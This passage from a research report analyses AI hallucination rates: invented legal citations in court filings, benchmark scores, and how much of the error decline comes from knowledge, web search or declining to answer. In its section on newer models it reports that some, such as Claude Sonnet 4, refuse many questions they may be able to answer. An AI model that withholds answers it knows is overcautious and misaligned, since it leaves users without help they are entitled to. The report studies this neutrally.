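On Vals AI's leaderboard for this test, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks, because a task counts as complete only if the model meets every criterion. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and completed 16.3% of the tasks.

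These two kinds of score are more consistent than they seem. If a task has 35 criteria and a model independently meets each one 96.3% of the time, it will meet all 35 only about 27% of the time. A lawyer who has to find the one flaw in a long document may care more about how often the model meets every criterion. But a missed criterion can be an omission or a false statement, so a score of 27.1% doesn't mean that the other 72.9% of tasks contained hallucinations.

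The overall scores on AA-Omniscience combine law with five other subjects, so the large drops in error shares during 2026 may not apply equally to law.

### The same requests to eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so these are the models that people without a lawyer were most likely to use.

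The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and Liu and colleagues checked all of them against two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the numbers belonged to different cases.

If each model wrote one document per prompt, the average document had about 11 citations. The last column of the table shows the probability that a document of that length would contain at least one false citation if errors were independent.

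| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 53% |

Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower the figures in the last column. But the figures still show why an error rate that sounds small can be a serious problem in a court filing, where one invented case may be enough for a sanction.

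GPT-5.1's rate is about a quarter of GPT-3.5's, a large improvement over the whole period. But GPT-5.1's rate is five times the lowest GPT-4o rate, and Liu and colleagues calculate that a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the increase is unclear. Obscure cases are harder to recall, but a shift toward them doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse, because GPT-4o cited the least familiar cases of all the models and had the lowest error rate. Other courts had cited the typical GPT-4o case as few as 105 times, compared with more than 500 times for the typical GPT-3.5 case.

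The experiment measured only the most obvious errors. If a model cited a real case for something the court never decided, the citation passed. The series also ends with GPT-5.1, before the models that made far fewer errors on general questions in 2026.

### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated, and most of them concern people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

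That count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes a decision when the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Lee (2026), a British barrister, counts suspected as well as confirmed cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, so his total of 100 can't be compared directly with Charlotin's figures.

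A growing total doesn't show that models are getting worse. The number of new cases in a year is the product of three quantities:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share of those that a court notices and a tracker finds

Suppose that over two years the use of AI triples, the share of filings with an invented citation halves, and courts become twice as likely to notice:

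| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share noticed and recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 600 |

The database of recorded cases can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. For example, if people wrote six times as many filings with AI, and each was half as likely to contain an invented citation, the number of recorded cases would still triple.

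Some evidence suggests that AI use in legal work has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which the share of summer associates (law students working at firms) who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. In Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025), nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers said they used AI for legal research. These surveys don't cover people representing themselves, who account for most of the recorded cases.

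Many cases involving AI hallucinations also go unrecorded. State trial courts handle the overwhelming majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely appear on Westlaw, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise in 2025. If it did, the article argues, people should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument has some force, but judges and opposing lawyers check citations in live disputes and have little reason to go back through closed ones. An invented case that nobody noticed in 2023 will probably stay unnoticed.

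### Are the numbers now falling?

The number of new cases began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

He may be right, but some of the decline could disappear as he finds more cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for the years before 2026. In mid-December 2025 the database had only 690 cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 250 cases from before 2026 were added later. Perhaps 80 of them were decided in the last two weeks of December, so most were probably older decisions that Charlotin found later. If he eventually finds 25% more cases for the third quarter of 2026, its total will be about 470, which is higher than the current figure for the first quarter.

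Even if cases really fell, models might not have improved. Lawyers who have read about sanctions may check their citations more carefully, and software can now do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and tested a GPT-5 system that searched legal databases to find them. It found 84.4% of the faulty citations, but judging by its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

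The system was good at detecting cases that didn't exist but found only 52.8% of wrong page references. If lawyers adopt tools like this, invented cases should decline faster in filings than subtler mistakes. Charlotin's count would then fall faster than the total number of errors.

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that invented citations in filings were increasing steadily and that the problem was not yet correcting itself. They also expect checking to take more work even if error rates fall, because newer models put more citations in each document and cheaper drafting may lead people to file more documents. Charlotin was less pessimistic, telling Robert that there aren't many cases "all things considered".

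The two views are partly about different things. A few thousand known cases are a tiny share of the world's litigation, but each one takes up the time of a judge and the other side, and a judge can't tell in advance which filings to trust.

Measuring the rate would require checking every citation in random samples of filings from different years, including years before ChatGPT, because people also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues' checking system found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use.

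## How much of the change comes from knowledge, from web search and from declining to answer?

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it has learned more facts, because it can search the web, or because it declines more questions. The share due to each varies between developers. On AA-Omniscience, which doesn't allow web search, abstention accounts for all or nearly all of the drop in errors from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, higher accuracy and more abstention contributed about equally to the drop. The effect of search is harder to measure separately. Search helps a lot with short factual questions, but much less with claims that depend on reading a source closely.

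### Splitting a fall in errors

The three measures that Artificial Analysis publishes fit together in a simple way:

error share = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

Higher accuracy lowers the first factor, and abstaining more lowers the second.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview make a good comparison because they were released three months apart and evaluated on the same test. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a conditional rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro at launch, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate 38 points lower, or 50%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In Artificial Analysis results from early 2026, accuracy was 56% for the first model and 55% for the second. The error share therefore fell from 0.44 × 88% = 38.7% to 0.45 × 50% = 22.5%, a drop of 16.2 points.

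To divide that drop between the two factors, multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other:

- accuracy: +1 point × 0.69 = +0.7 points
- conditional rate: −38 points × 0.445 = −16.9 points

The two parts always add up to the total. Accuracy fell slightly here, so the whole improvement came from the conditional rate. If we instead use the 53% accuracy Gemini 3 Pro had at launch, higher accuracy would explain 1.4 points of an 18.9-point drop, so the conclusion hardly changes.

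The table applies the same method to other pairs of models on the original version of the test. Most of the inputs are whole percentages, so each part could be off by about a point.

| Older and newer model | Change in error share | Part from accuracy | Part from conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −16.2 | +0.7 | −16.9 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | −12.4 | −15.0 | +2.6 |
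| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | −18.9 | −2.9 | −16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.7 | −11.3 | −4.2 | −7.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | +1.8 | −1.2 | +3.0 |

OpenAI's early progress came entirely from higher accuracy, and most of its later progress came from models declining to answer more often. The error share fell by about 30.5 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, with 15.8 points due to higher accuracy and 14.7 to a lower conditional rate.

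Newer models don't always abstain more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its conditional rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The net score stayed level because the additional right and wrong answers cancelled out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain, and that its conditional rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

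Accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA rose when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, although its knowledge had not changed. A model that starts declining to answer will decline some questions it would have got right, and the formula counts those as lost knowledge. This could explain the point of accuracy that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost.

### Do newer models know less, or just answer less?

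*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) studied this problem on a larger scale by asking 201 models from 27 developers about increasingly obscure facts. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask when a university, museum or bridge opened. Another 345 ask for a named computer scientist's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work.

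On the three hardest tiers, Li calculated wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals combined. This is close to the conditional hallucination rate.

| Models | Wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 98–99% |
| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Claude models, average | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
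| GPT-5 nano and mini | 3–4% |

Li calls this ratio a "vendor fingerprint". The term fits Anthropic, whose models ranged from 3% to 28%. It fits OpenAI and Google less well, since OpenAI's models lie at both ends of the table and Google's larger models ranged from 10% to 90%. The ratio seems to reflect choices that developers make for each generation of models, which they can change quickly.

The ratios also depend on the prompt. About 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers are about computer scientists, and their prompts include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. That may be one reason Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio was only 10% here, compared with a conditional rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience. Li also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort questions into the hardest tiers, so its result is less comparable with those of the other models.

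Some newer models answered fewer questions correctly than their predecessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, refusals rose from 15% of questions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% with Claude Sonnet 4. Scores also fell among the larger Claude models, from 73.5% for Opus 4.6 to 67.6% for Opus 4.7 and 61.9% for Opus 4.8, and the later models refused more often.

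Li suggests that much of this decline reflects caution rather than lost knowledge. If Sonnet 4 had lost knowledge but kept its predecessor's policy on when to answer, it would have given more wrong answers, not more refusals, so the policy must have changed. It is unclear how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly.

With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose by 14.6 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by 11.0, a drop Li attributes largely to more refusals. Because each comparison uses the same model, scores can evidently change by more than ten points without any change in the model's stored knowledge, although reasoning may also help a model retrieve facts.

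But an older model's answers are weak evidence of which facts a newer one contains if the developer retrained the model between versions. Li tested for this by checking how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions on rare facts. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably share the same weights, matched on 56% of the questions that both got wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 matched on none of the 15 that they both got wrong. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Anthropic changed the model substantially, and Opus 4.7 may have lost facts that Opus 4.6 had.

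Li accepts that Claude Sonnet 4 plausibly knows some of the answers it declines to give, but that this is unproven. A direct test would be to make it answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's additional answers were right, so it knew some of the answers it had withheld, but not many. The figure may differ for Claude Sonnet 4, which is a different model and was asked different questions. Caution probably explains a good part of Claude Sonnet 4's lower score, but Li's data aren't enough to measure how much.

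### How much does web search help?

Web search accounts for a great deal of the change on short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. At most 4.9% of its answers were therefore wrong, compared with 44% without search in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, though the two tests used different settings. There is little room for further improvement, because about 3% of the questions are faulty.

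Search also seems to narrow the gap between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results from FACTS, a set of tests that includes one on answering from memory and one on answering with search.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

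The two columns come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of search. Still, the best and worst of these models are 46 points apart when they answer from memory and only 11 points apart when they can search. A model that answers few questions correctly from memory can do nearly as well as one that answers many, if both can look up the answer.

In OpenAI's tests on real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5 made far fewer major errors than o3. Both models could browse the web, so the improvement didn't come from adding search, though GPT-5 may have used search better.

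### HalluHard: checking what the sources contain

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because short questions had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on programming. For law, they reused questions from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools and added 50 based on past California bar exams. Half the questions on academic research come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

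Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question, then a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

Fan and colleagues limited costs by using 100 opening questions in each of the three citation-based subjects and checking up to five randomly chosen claims per reply. An automatic judge searched for the cited source, read the full text where it could, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed as cited and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, the whole reply failed if the judge found even one invented package, import or function.

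In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. Anyone who checked only whether the paper existed would have missed the error.

Fan and colleagues ran two models both with and without search, which gives a much cleaner comparison than the FACTS results.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
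|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average, 30.2%. Search lowered Claude's average by about 30 points and GPT-5.2's by about 16. By comparison, the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 11 points lower than GPT-5 Thinking when neither used search. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law, and Claude did slightly worse in programming.

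These averages combine the share of faulty claims in three subjects with the share of faulty replies in programming, so a rate of 30.2% doesn't mean that 30.2% of statements were false. A true claim can also count as faulty if the cited source doesn't support it or the citation gives the wrong year. This measure is closer to Magesh and colleagues' broad definition of hallucination than to a count of false statements.

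The judge also makes mistakes. Two graduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten research replies. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. An error rate near 30% could therefore be off by several points, although this matters less when comparing models with and without search.

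### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated faulty references from claims that the cited source didn't support. A claim can have both faults.

| Model | Faulty reference | Unsupported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
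| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the faulty references. Most of the remaining errors were details that the source didn't contain. Paper titles appear all over the web, but detailed findings are often only in the full text. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have filled in details from a summary. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains part of Claude's lead.

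In the three subjects that required citations, error rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they found that some wrong references reappeared in later replies. About 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166), compared with about 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 (10 of 256). Repeated references can therefore explain only a small part of Claude's later errors. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for more specific details, which may be harder to get right.

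In programming conversations, errors became less common as the conversation went on. The first request was usually broad, such as building a whole program, while later ones asked for a particular fix, which gave the model less opportunity to make things up.

More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every effort setting. Longer reasoning often led to longer answers with more citations, which meant more claims that could be wrong.

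Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. The hallucinations about real items resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers. A real but obscure title may be just familiar enough to keep a model from declining to answer.

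The HalluHard paper tested only models from 2025, so the 30.2% doesn't describe the best models of late 2026. Newer tests have started to check for the same fault. In the current version of Harvey's legal test run by Artificial Analysis, a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion.

### Which stages of training deserve the credit?

Reasonable evidence, almost all of it indirect, suggests that the gains in knowledge come from pretraining and the gains in abstention from later training.

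The best evidence on knowledge comes from open models, whose sizes are public. Li found that accuracy on obscure facts rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 points per month of later release, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval extends to 0.33 points per month, so a gain of up to 4 points a year remains possible. Scores on reasoning tests rose much faster at a fixed size. Better training methods thus seem to improve reasoning without helping models store many more facts.

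Artificial Analysis (2026) also finds a strong link between accuracy and size in open models. If the same is true of commercial models, larger models probably account for much of the rise in accuracy on AA-Omniscience. At the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, Artificial Analysis suggested that the model might be much larger than its competitors, but it inferred this from the score itself, because Google doesn't publish the model's size.

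The evidence on abstention is stronger for small open models because experiments have shown that changing the reward changes how often they decline to answer. For commercial models, researchers can only look for patterns consistent with such a change. The two Gemini models have the same knowledge cutoff, January 2025, and nearly the same accuracy, so Google may well have changed how the model responds without repeating its pretraining. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google used reinforcement learning on reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, but did not disclose the number of parameters or the training methods. That description does not explain the 38-point drop in the conditional rate.

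OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is no more specific. It credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their effects. Its internal hallucination rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol probably don't help either, because they seem to measure false claims about the model itself, not about the world. The rates differ by about a factor of three, and OpenAI says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities.

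It is sometimes unclear which model produced an answer. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safety system passed about 8% of the tasks in the overall index to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were scientific questions, some of them from AA-Omniscience.

Developers could answer much of this question by publishing results for the same model after each stage of training, including a run in which it has to answer every question. OpenAI published a similar comparison of GPT-4's calibration in 2023.

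### What this means for someone reading an answer

A user with a single answer can't see how many similar questions the model would have declined, so the relevant measure is the share of given answers that are wrong. On AA-Omniscience, excluding partial answers, it fell from about 41% for Gemini 3 Pro to 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This improvement is real but smaller than the fall in the error share, because the newer model also answers fewer questions.

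Improvements from abstention can also disappear when the model has to answer, for example to fill in a form with required fields. Suppose both Gemini models had to answer every question and 9% of their additional answers were right, as with GPT-5-mini. Both would then be wrong about 43% of the time, so the newer model would lose its advantage. An improvement from knowledge would remain, because the model would still give the right answers.

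If an answer shows no sources, the user also can't tell whether the model looked it up or recalled it, so a low error rate measured with search may not apply. Even when an answer shows sources, they may not support its claims. In HalluHard's research questions, about 30% of the claims Claude Opus 4.5 made with search failed the check. Among claims whose reference was correct, about 24% still failed because the source didn't support them. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 53% and 49%. Confirming that a cited paper exists is therefore only slightly reassuring, and the user needs to find the passage that supports the claim.
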